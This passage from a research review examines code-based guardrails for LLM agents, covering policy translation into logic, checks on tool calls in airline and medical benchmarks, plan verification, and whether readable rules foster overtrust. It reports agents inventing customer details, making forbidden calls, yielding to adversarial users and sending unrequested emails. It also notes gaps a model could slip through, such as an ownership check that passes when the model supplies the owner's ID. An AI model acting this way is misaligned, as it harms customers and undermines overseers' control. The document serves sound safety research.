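2. It translates the logic back into English, without seeing the original rule.
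3. It translates the new English into logic again.
4. An SMT solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

If they differ, at least one translation changed the meaning. A language model then looks for the first step that went wrong, and the system repeats the process from there.

The team tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without repairs, the two logical versions matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. The best result after repairs was 94.7%, for the wildlife rules, when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude diagnosed the errors. The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else, which are also common in refund policies.

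A match does not prove that the translation is right. Suppose an airline's rule is "No refund after the customer has flown, unless the airline cancels a later flight", and the first translation into logic drops the exception. The English version made from it would be "No refund after the customer has flown". Translating that back into logic would give a perfect match, because the solver doesn't compare either logical version with the original sentence.

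Amrollahi and colleagues estimated how often this happens by using a small language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. The model classed the two versions as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that matched and 29% of those that did not, so matching is some evidence of a faithful translation. The 16% is uncertain because the small model is known to be influenced by shared wording and was not trained on legal text.

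*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a policy into a specification, writes code to check it, and proves in Lean that the code meets the specification. This is a stronger kind of proof than LEANGUARD's, but it also cannot show whether the model misread the policy.

A company can spend hours correcting such misreadings in a policy, which it translates once, but nobody can do that for every answer a chatbot gives. Translation is therefore more promising for rules about tool calls, because the calls already arrive as structured data and only the policy needs translating. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to turn an agent's instructions and written policies into Cedar rules. On a set of medical tasks, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded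 rules. A rule can still mistranslate the sentence it covers, so somebody has to compare the rules with the policy.

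## Rules that test an agent's actions

To cancel a booking, an agent has to send the airline's software a request such as this one:

```
cancel_ticket(user_id = "U482", ticket_id = "T9037")
```

A message telling a customer about a cancellation can be worded in countless ways, but this request has one function name and two named fields, which a program can read without interpreting prose. The program can then look up ticket T9037 in the database to find out who owns it, when the customer paid and whether anyone has flown on it.

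A call is easy to check when each function does one narrow thing and the relevant facts are in a database. A structured format alone isn't enough. An agent that runs commands on a computer also sends structured requests, but the single field of each request can hold an entire program. By Rice's theorem, no checker can always decide what such a program will do.

### Six kinds of symbolic check

Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, considered six kinds of symbolic check. (An API is the set of functions that one program offers to others.)

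| Check | What the code does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a call's arguments against a rule or a database | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this user |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output that has the wrong form | Reject anything that is neither a valid call to an airline function nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Tests the order of events | Block every other function until the user has logged in |
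| Information flow | Tracks where data can go | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without the model | Get the customer's consent before cancelling |
| Response template | Sends fixed text in place of the model's | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

Text filters can't reliably judge whether the model has described a cancellation accurately. Response templates avoid this problem because code writes the description from the database.

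All six give guarantees only if no call can bypass them. They also need a precise rule to enforce.

### Benchmarks rarely state a rule

In the first of three studies, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents. Of these, 68 (85%) gave the agent no verifiable requirement. Seven gave one, and five were unclear.

One benchmark requires agents to refuse to help forge a passport but never instructs them to put safety before the user's request. Two others conflict on privacy, since one requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while the other requires it to judge whether sharing suits the social setting. A benchmark for sales software has two nearly identical questions about whether a potential customer is worth pursuing. The agent must answer one and refuse the other as a breach of privacy, and no sensible rule would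 produce both results.

Two of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements have rules that apply only to particular tasks. The other five, all for agents with a narrow job, have rules for everything the agent does. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has rules of this kind. Companies may write more precise rules than researchers do, since a benchmark mainly reflects what its designers wanted to measure.

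### Which requirements code can enforce

The second study took 126 requirements from three domains and asked whether any of the six checks could enforce each one. The airline requirements came from *τ²-Bench*, and the others concerned a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126, or 74%:

- 42 of 51 for the airline
- 17 of 18 for the car
- 34 of 57 for medical records

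API validation alone was enough for about two-thirds of the 93. Only five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more engineering work. Most of the checks are a few lines of ordinary code.

However, the 74% applies to policies that somebody had already written precisely. Most of the 80 benchmarks had no such policy, so Hong and colleagues could not include them.

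The medical policy is also artificial. The original benchmark had no safety policy, so the team had GPT-5.2 write 50 verifiable rules and added 38 from an automated analysis of possible hazards. After the team removed statements that were not really requirements for the agent, 57 remained. Code can enforce 60% of these, the lowest share of the three policies, even though asking for verifiable rules might be expected to raise it. Without the medical policy, the total would rise to 86%. The more serious concern is that nobody knows whether a hospital would choose these rules.

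Ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules also needed knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so the team never built those checks. These rules are "enforceable" only in the sense that code could apply them if an expert supplied the facts. Dosage mistakes may matter more to patients than most of the errors that the finished checks prevent.

### Runs with and without the checks

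In the third study, the team ran agents on the three sets of tasks with and without the checks. The prompt included the full policy in every run. The medical agents without checks had either eight specific functions or two general ones that let them write their own database requests. The team also wrote adversarial medical tasks, in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule.

| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
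|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5, eight functions | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, GPT-5, two general functions | 39% | 64% | 67% (with eight functions) |
| Adversarial medical, GPT-5, eight functions | 62% | not measured | not measured |
| Adversarial medical, GPT-5, two general functions | 78% | not measured | not measured |

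With the checks, no run broke an enforceable rule. This was certain in advance, because the same code blocked forbidden calls and counted violations. In the runs without checks, the code only recorded forbidden calls. The lack of violations in the checked runs therefore shows that the checks ran, but not that they express the policy correctly or that the agents were safe in other ways.

The car benchmark has its own measure of compliance, which relies partly on a language model as judge. With the checks, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is better evidence than the zero because the team didn't design the measure. The score also suggests that some runs still broke the policy.

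The figures for unsafe behavior in runs without checks may be too high. Many checks need a fact that the original function didn't ask for. For example, the cancellation function took only a ticket number, but the ownership check also needs a user ID. To apply such checks, the team paused the agent, had it repeat the call with the extra field, and then returned it to its original path. If the agent couldn't supply the ID, the team counted the run as unsafe, even though the customer might have owned the ticket.

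The same design leaves a gap in the ownership check, because the user ID comes from the model. If the model fills in the owner's ID for a customer who never proved their identity, the check passes. A developer can close this gap by taking the ID from the customer's login.

Task success didn't fall in any of the comparisons. The improvements for the car and for the medical agent with eight functions were too large to put down to chance. The airline improvements could be due to chance, and the one for GPT-5 was a single task out of 50. The results are good evidence that these checks don't reduce success much, and weaker evidence that they generally improve it.

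### Requirements that code could not enforce

Hong and colleagues sort the requirements that code could not enforce into four kinds:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant must stay neutral in tone.
- **Not making things up.** The airline agent must not give information that came from neither the user nor its tools.
- **Following a procedure.** The airline agent must ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
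- **Common sense.** The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

A developer can sometimes change a requirement so that code can enforce it. For the procedure, one agent could collect the user's details, then hand over to a second that handles the trip. For compensation, the table compares the team's exact match on the word "compensation" with a looser rule that searches for the word anywhere in the message.

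| Customer's message | Explicit request? | Exact match allows compensation? | Search for the word allows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'd like compensation for the delay" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You should pay for my hotel" | Yes | No | No |
| "I don't want compensation, I just want to get home" | No | No | Yes |

The exact match refuses two of the three customers who asked. The looser rule refuses one of them but opens the functions for a customer who said no. The airline can't solve this by having the assistant tell customers which word to type, because the original policy forbids the assistant from raising compensation itself.

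The exact match still guarantees the airline that nobody gets a certificate without typing the word. But most customers who ask in their own words would get nothing unless the assistant passed them to staff.

### How many rules does an agent need?

The airline agent's actions seem to need few rules, contrary to the sceptic's third premise that covering a language model's outputs takes many. The agent's whole policy has 51 requirements, and *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the enforceable part of a similar policy in 24 formulas, which one person could read in an afternoon.

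However, even a narrow agent might need more rules than its benchmark has. The medical assistant had only eight functions, but its automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many overlapped, since a language model merged a sample of 205 into 77. Still, the result suggests that a policy's length depends partly on how hard people look for hazards.

General-purpose agents are a harder case, as work on AgentSpec illustrates. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing rules about agents' actions. One of their examples concerns an assistant that can send money:

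```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, it pauses and asks the user. Other rules can stop the agent, make it take a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the step. The last option makes the rule depend on a model's judgement again.

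Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for 750 risky instructions to a coding agent and 12 for 250 dangerous tasks given to a household robot. One rule about pouring liquids dealt with 96 of the robot's tasks. The team wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its 25 risk categories, so their coverage may be less efficient than it looks. They acknowledge that new risks would need more rules.

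The short rules also depend on lists that people have to maintain. The pouring rule lets the robot pour only onto objects that someone has listed as safe to get wet, such as a houseplant. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The coding agent's rules flagged 333 programs, and human reviewers judged 58 of those harmless and let them run.

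Having a language model write the rules saves work but introduces other errors. OpenAI's o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its rule on deleting important files sometimes covered only the files named in its examples.

So the third premise is weak for an agent with a few narrow functions and strong for one that can run any program or visit any website. Developers can make an agent more like the first kind by removing functions. In the medical tests, replacing the two general functions with eight specific ones cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 39% to 23% before anyone added a check, but task success also fell from 64% to 59%.

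### Do safe steps make a safe task?

Suppose a customer wants to move to an earlier flight. The agent cancels the old ticket, which the rules allow, and then tries to book the new one. The code correctly blocks the booking because the customer's payment method isn't valid for it. Both decisions follow the rules, but the customer now has no flight. Refusing an action may therefore be unsafe halfway through a task, even though it is a safe fallback for a refund.

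Critics of step-by-step checking cite *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) most often for this problem. The study tested two small open-weight models on the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*. In the guarded version, one model played three roles: the planner chose the next step, the actor proposed a call, and the verifier approved or rejected it. The actor could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in a row the software accepted the last proposal anyway.

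For GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of proposals that broke the rules. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks succeeded without a violation. The table compares the unguarded agent with the version whose verifier had the safety rules.

| Model and tasks | Success, unguarded | Success, with verifier | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
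| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding it did not raise the figures much. The "tax" in the title refers to extra computation, since the guarded agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

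Dantas and colleagues explain the result by arguing that agents look for other unsafe routes when a check blocks their first one. The study's evidence for this is weak. The main problem it found was that agents made up identifying details instead of getting them from the customer, and the example it describes comes from an unguarded run, where nothing had blocked the agent.

A simpler explanation is that the verifier's instructions required it to approve any function that searches for a customer's record, because an agent needs such a search to establish who the customer is. The verifier therefore had little chance of stopping an agent that searched with invented details. This probably explains how it could stop 94.1% of the bad proposals it was looking for while 93.7% of that model's retail runs, according to the paper's table, contained made-up or unsupported data.

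The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of forbidden actions an agent proposes during a task. At a block rate of 94.1% per forbidden proposal, a run with five such proposals has about a 26% chance that at least one gets through, if the misses are independent.

Sah and colleagues stress that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but the agents rarely succeeded without one either. Runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejection or other error. Sometimes a rejection worked as intended. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The agent was about to issue it when the verifier rejected the refund because the booking record was more than a day old. The agent then explained the policy and passed the customer to staff.

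Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as very low, because it rests on one study that nobody has replicated. They name two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safe tasks. On one, even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint, but that test did not block any actions.

### Why the Carnegie Mellon results look better

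The two studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. Neither found that checks changed overall success much, apart from some improvements in the Carnegie Mellon tests. The contrast comes mostly from comparing overall success with *safe* success, which Hong and colleagues didn't report in the same sense. They counted only violations of rules that their code could enforce, so a successful run could still include invented information.

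Two other differences in design favour the Carnegie Mellon study. Its checks were code that read the database, while the verifier in the other study was a small language model judging its own proposals. It also used GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are much stronger than the other study's two open-weight models and may be better at using an error message to find a permitted action.

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker more fairly by running both with the same models on the same tasks. A monitor based on AgentSpec produced more violation-free successes than a language-model judge in seven of eight combinations of model and customer-service domain. The largest difference was 10 percentage points, and several were under 3. Checking with code therefore seems to help, but the choice of checker probably explains only part of the gap. The strength of the model also matters. Claude Opus 4.6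 completed 52% of the airline tasks without a violation when no checker was used, so a figure below 5% shouldn't be taken as typical of stronger agents.

Blocking an agent's actions can raise its success, partly because of how the benchmark is scored. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task in *τ²-Bench* requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make the correct change, and that the final state of the database has to be right. One forbidden cancellation makes that state wrong, and the agent may be unable to undo it.

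Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of a weak agent's failures on the airline tasks were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no function returned an error. Four checks written in ordinary code raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same improvement. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team didn't repeat that test. The weaker model's improvement was concentrated in tasks where a check had refused an action.

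The team then compared every refusal with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its refusals. The baggage check was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals, and the other 40 blocked calls that the correct solution needed.

Reddy and colleagues also found that a good refusal isn't always enough. In one task, the check kept blocking the agent, which never found an acceptable plan in five attempts. In the retail domain, where the functions already enforced many of the rules, extra checks didn't help. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, but the team attributes it largely to a mistake in one check.

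### Checking the plan as well as the step

A check on each call can enforce any rule that depends only on what has already happened. For example, the airline policy in *Soteria* requires that

for every cancellation *c*, there is an earlier check *c*′ of the same reservation that found no flown flights.

When the agent asks to cancel, *c*′ is either in the record or not, so the code can decide immediately whether to allow the call. But some rules require a later action. One rule in *Soteria* requires an agent that has written a file to read it back to confirm the result. When the agent asks to write the file, the record can't show whether it will read it back later, and blocking calls can't make it do so.

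He and colleagues therefore have the agent write a plan first, as a flowchart in a restricted language. A program then tries to prove that every call in the plan meets its function's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In their example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and then cancels it. The program rejects this plan before the agent calls any function, because the plan never checks whether the customer has flown.

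The agent can still depart from its plan, so code also checks each call as it arrives. If the code blocks a call, the agent can look through the remaining steps of the plan for another way to continue. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column has only one figure because no completed task broke a formal rule.

| Tasks | No checks: completed | No checks: completed without a violation | AgentSpec rules: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed |
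|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Files, terminal and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The improvements in customer service are large, but the absence of violations again follows from using the same rules to block actions and to count violations. The team also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than new tasks.

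The guarantee comes from the checks on individual calls. When the team removed those checks from the airline tests and kept the proved plans, GPT-5.4 mini committed 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. The team didn't test its own step checks without a plan, so it's unclear how much the plans contributed to the rise in success. Planning also adds expense. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without checks.

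*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a less demanding way to help an agent recover. While the model is generating a call, an SMT solver checks it against rules about the order of calls, and the model must produce an alternative if the call would break one. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-5's compliance with these rules rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. But the alternative only replaces the next call, and a permitted call can still leave the agent with no way to finish the task.

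Plans helped least where agents had the broadest tools. On the tasks with files, a terminal and documents, Opus 4.6 left over 80% unfinished with *Soteria*. It completed more tasks without checks, but broke a rule in more than half of those it completed.

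## Does a readable rule layer lead people to trust it too much?

A check can stop an agent from making a forbidden call, but people still have to watch for whatever the rules don't cover. Critics suspect that readable rules make this harder because they give only the appearance of transparency. This charge is partly about people, and it combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

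- Readers overestimate how well they understand the rules.
- Visible rules make people less watchful.
- Organisations present the existence of rules as evidence of safety.

### Do readers overestimate their understanding?

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described and named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same illusion about devices in three studies with 607 people.

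The fall in ratings may not measure only overconfidence, because some of it may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in understanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms.

It is also unclear how well the illusion transfers to rules. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. A single rule, such as "no refund once the customer has flown", is much like a step in a procedure. Predicting what 500 rules with exceptions will do together is more like explaining a machine. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts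 produce the result. Someone who reads "block abusive messages" could make this mistake, because the rule makes its purpose obvious without showing how the system recognises abuse.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to a machine-learning system that predicted whether borrowers would default. For each loan request, a spreadsheet showed how much each fact, such as the borrower's credit history, raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 worked alone online. The table gives their average ratings of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7.

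| After participants had… | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seen predictions without explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicted its output in eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seen their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and online participants averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The online group's ratings of their own understanding barely changed until they saw their results. People can apparently write an explanation of a system and take a test on it without noticing how little they understand. However, the study had no group that skipped the test, and anyone might lower a rating after a poor score. The system was also a set of 100 decision trees, which is much harder to predict than most rule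 layers.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a problem that seems even more relevant to rule layers. Participants rated explanations easiest when they understood what the explanation stated but misjudged what it left out. A manager who reads that an assistant never refunds a flown trip might assume that it can't hand out compensation certificates either.

The evidence for overconfidence is mixed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a study in which showing people a model's workings improved their actual understanding but did not significantly change how much they felt they understood. Vatsa and colleagues found that people often misread short access policies, but a misreading shows overconfidence only if the reader feels sure of it. Overconfidence therefore seems likely for long rule bases with exceptions or vague conditions,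 and much less likely for a few plain prohibitions.

### Do visible rules make people less watchful?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount. A longer version used six more facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions.

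People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Most measures of fuzzy interpretability don't include this kind of test. But on ordinary apartments, these people followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the long formula's predictions. People would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the team included apartments with odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. The table shows how people responded to apartments with this layout.

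| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were ten times lower | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction first | Yes |
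| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

In the first three experiments, there was no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price for a milder case with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

These results support the claim that transparency can make people less watchful, but not the usual explanation that they trust the model more. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were more confident in the model by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no significant difference. The team thinks the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, which fits the finding that a one-line warning removed the effect. The long formula seems to have been the most distracting, since people who saw it did worst at predicting the model's output, although the team had not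 planned that comparison.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that rule lists, or users with expertise, might give different results. Their participants also had to decide whether to follow advice, which most people who encounter a rule layer don't have to do. When code refuses a refund, for example, nobody makes that decision. Watchfulness matters more for a clerk who reviews flagged cases, or for a customer deciding whether to believe a reply that has passed the checks. The experiments suggest two easy precautions for the clerk. The software could point out what is unusual about a case, and the clerk could form an opinion before seeing which rules applied.

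Recent studies of language models give some reason for concern:

- **Reasoning.** *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had people read a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of it flawed. People who trusted and agreed with the model more also detected fewer errors. But this is a correlation, and someone who misses an error has no reason to distrust the model.
- **Warnings.** In *Are You Sure?* (2026), people used AI agents that were under attack, with one of three kinds of guardrail. Those who missed an attack often trusted the system more afterwards. Participants also took security warnings as a sign that the system was trustworthy, and one remarked that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety".
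- **Flags in ordinary use.** In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser extension that flagged worrying replies. Nearly all of them reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the effects on their trust and behaviour were mixed.

The second study comes closest to the sceptic's worry because its participants treated signs of protection as reasons to trust, but it tested warnings, not readable rules. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, regardless of its content.

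We know of no study that directly tests whether people trust a language model too much because they can read the rules around it, though one may exist. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two groups the same chatbot with the same rule layer and showing the rules to only one group. They would plant mistakes that no rule covers and count how many people noticed them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of people who notice, they would need about 390 people in each group. A third group could read irrelevant rules, which would show whether people respond to what the rules contain or just to the presence of rules.

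### Do organisations present rules as evidence of safety?

There are examples of readable rule layers leading people to trust them too much, but no study seems to have measured how common this is. TC260 treats the number of rules as a sign of safety by requiring a library of at least 10,000 keywords, although it also requires tests of the model's answers. AWS makes a different kind of overstatement by advertising a real measurement, its 99% figure, in misleading terms.

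Someone who knows only that an AI assistant has guardrails cannot tell which situations they cover. Fo, an assistant that handles a user's email, has guardrails that can hold back a message until the user replies. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that Fo with guardrails still decides to send many of the same unrequested emails as the version without them. Where no guardrail applies, as when Fo accepts a meeting in an email thread that the user handed over, it commits the user just as readily as the version without guardrails.

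In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic tried to measure what each guardrail contributes. Their guardrails are instructions in a prompt, not checks in code. In one test, GPT-4o rated 4,870 CVs as high or low quality, and the aim was to match the ratings of professional evaluators. The team wrote seven instructions, including a deliberately false one that described weak CVs as strong.

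The method gives each instruction a probability of being switched on, and then repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Propose new probabilities for the seven instructions.
2. Toss a weighted coin for each instruction, and collect the model's ratings with the instructions that come up heads.
3. Compare the share of CVs that the model rates as high quality with the share that the experts do.
4. Usually keep the new probabilities if the shares are closer than before, and sometimes keep them even if they are not, so that the search explores widely.

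An instruction should improve the match with the experts if its average probability ends up well above 0.5, and worsen it if that probability ends up well below 0.5. Trying all 128 combinations of instructions on every CV would have taken 623,360 requests to GPT-4o, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings.

| Instruction | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Judge experience, career profile, gaps and skills | 0.37 |
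| Look for features that experts associate with good CVs | 0.36 |
| Look for features that good CVs had in past data | 0.64 |
| Ignore the applicant's name | 0.41 |
| Ignore gender | 0.42 |
| Ignore ethnicity | 0.52 |
| Look for features of weak CVs (deliberately false) | 0.35 |

Two sensible instructions based on experts' ideas scored almost as badly as the false one. Das Antar and colleagues think the two were redundant with the instruction based on past data. When the team tested those two without the others, their average scores rose to 0.54 and 0.58. The value of a guardrail can therefore depend on which others are present, so a list of guardrails doesn't show how much each one helps.

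But the measurements are weaker than the averages suggest. The range of plausible values for every instruction in the table includes 0.5, even for the false one, so the method did not clearly establish that any of them helped or hurt. Step 3 also has a flaw. If the experts rate a share *p* of the CVs as high quality and the model rates a share *q*, the method scores the match by

1 / *D*, where *D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

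*D* is zero, the best possible score, whenever *p* = *q*. If the experts rated half the CVs as high quality and the model chose the other half, *D* would still be zero.

The team did check individual ratings at the end, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong "high" ratings and missed good CVs. GPT-4o scored 0.65 without guardrails, 0.68 with the best fixed combination and 0.71 when the software tossed the coins again for every CV. These gains are modest, and the results tables include no margins of error. The method with the highest score also meant that two identical applicants could face different instructions by chance, and consistent treatment is one of the main reasons for having written rules.

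A second test shows why agreement with data can't determine which rules to keep. Its target was whether defendants had reoffended within two years, rather than expert opinion. The method rejected instructions to ignore a defendant's name, gender and ethnicity, which each averaged 0.36. But a court may want to ignore ethnicity because using it would be unjust, even if it improves predictions.

Das Antar and colleagues provide evidence that a list of rules is a poor guide to safety. They also warn that organisations could use claims about alignment to justify biased practices, but they don't report a case of this, so their study isn't evidence that organisations commonly present such a list as proof of safety.

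### Contesting, tracing and repairing decisions

Even if readable rules do make some people less watchful, one advantage is that their faults are easier to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on this to design their own experiments. The numbers in the formula distracted people pricing an apartment, but the researchers had time to look for weaknesses and could see that it valued bathrooms too highly. They therefore knew that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms would expose the fault, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

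Readable rules also let outsiders contest a decision. If an airline's check refuses every refund after the departure date, a customer whose flight was cancelled can point out that the policy depends on whether they flew. This works only if the airline discloses the rule. People named David Mayer could not contest ChatGPT's filter this way, because OpenAI did not explain how it worked.

Some rules are safer to disclose than others. A customer who knows the condition on the refund function still can't change the flight status in the database. But an attacker who sees a list of forbidden words can avoid them, so a company may have good reason to keep the list private and let an independent auditor inspect it.

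Auditors can trace a block to its cause if the software records the rule and the facts it used. If a refund is refused, for example, the record might show that the database wrongly listed the customer as having flown, or that the rule itself was wrong. These faults need different repairs, and the refusal alone would not show which one occurred. If the rule relied on a model's judgement, the record would show that judgement but not necessarily the reason for it.

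Engineers can then repair the fault without retraining the model. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, for example, a developer could rewrite the faulty baggage check and leave the accurate cancellation check alone. As with XCON, changing one rule may affect others, so the developer should also compare the old and new versions on cases where the results were meant to stay the same.

All of this makes a company more accountable, but it doesn't assure anyone that harm won't occur. Appeals and audits usually begin after somebody notices a decision. An airline could explain every refusal perfectly and still pay wrongful refunds every day, because the customers who receive them won't appeal. Conversely, a solver could prove that a huge rule base never refunds a flown trip, even if customers it wrongly refuses get no explanation that anyone can follow.

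Good records can still help a company find harms that nobody reports, if it also examines decisions that its rules allowed. If 1 refund in 200 is wrongful, a random sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of containing at least one. The auditor has to compare each sampled refund with evidence from outside the rule layer, such as boarding records, because checking it against the same rules and database would repeat the mistake.
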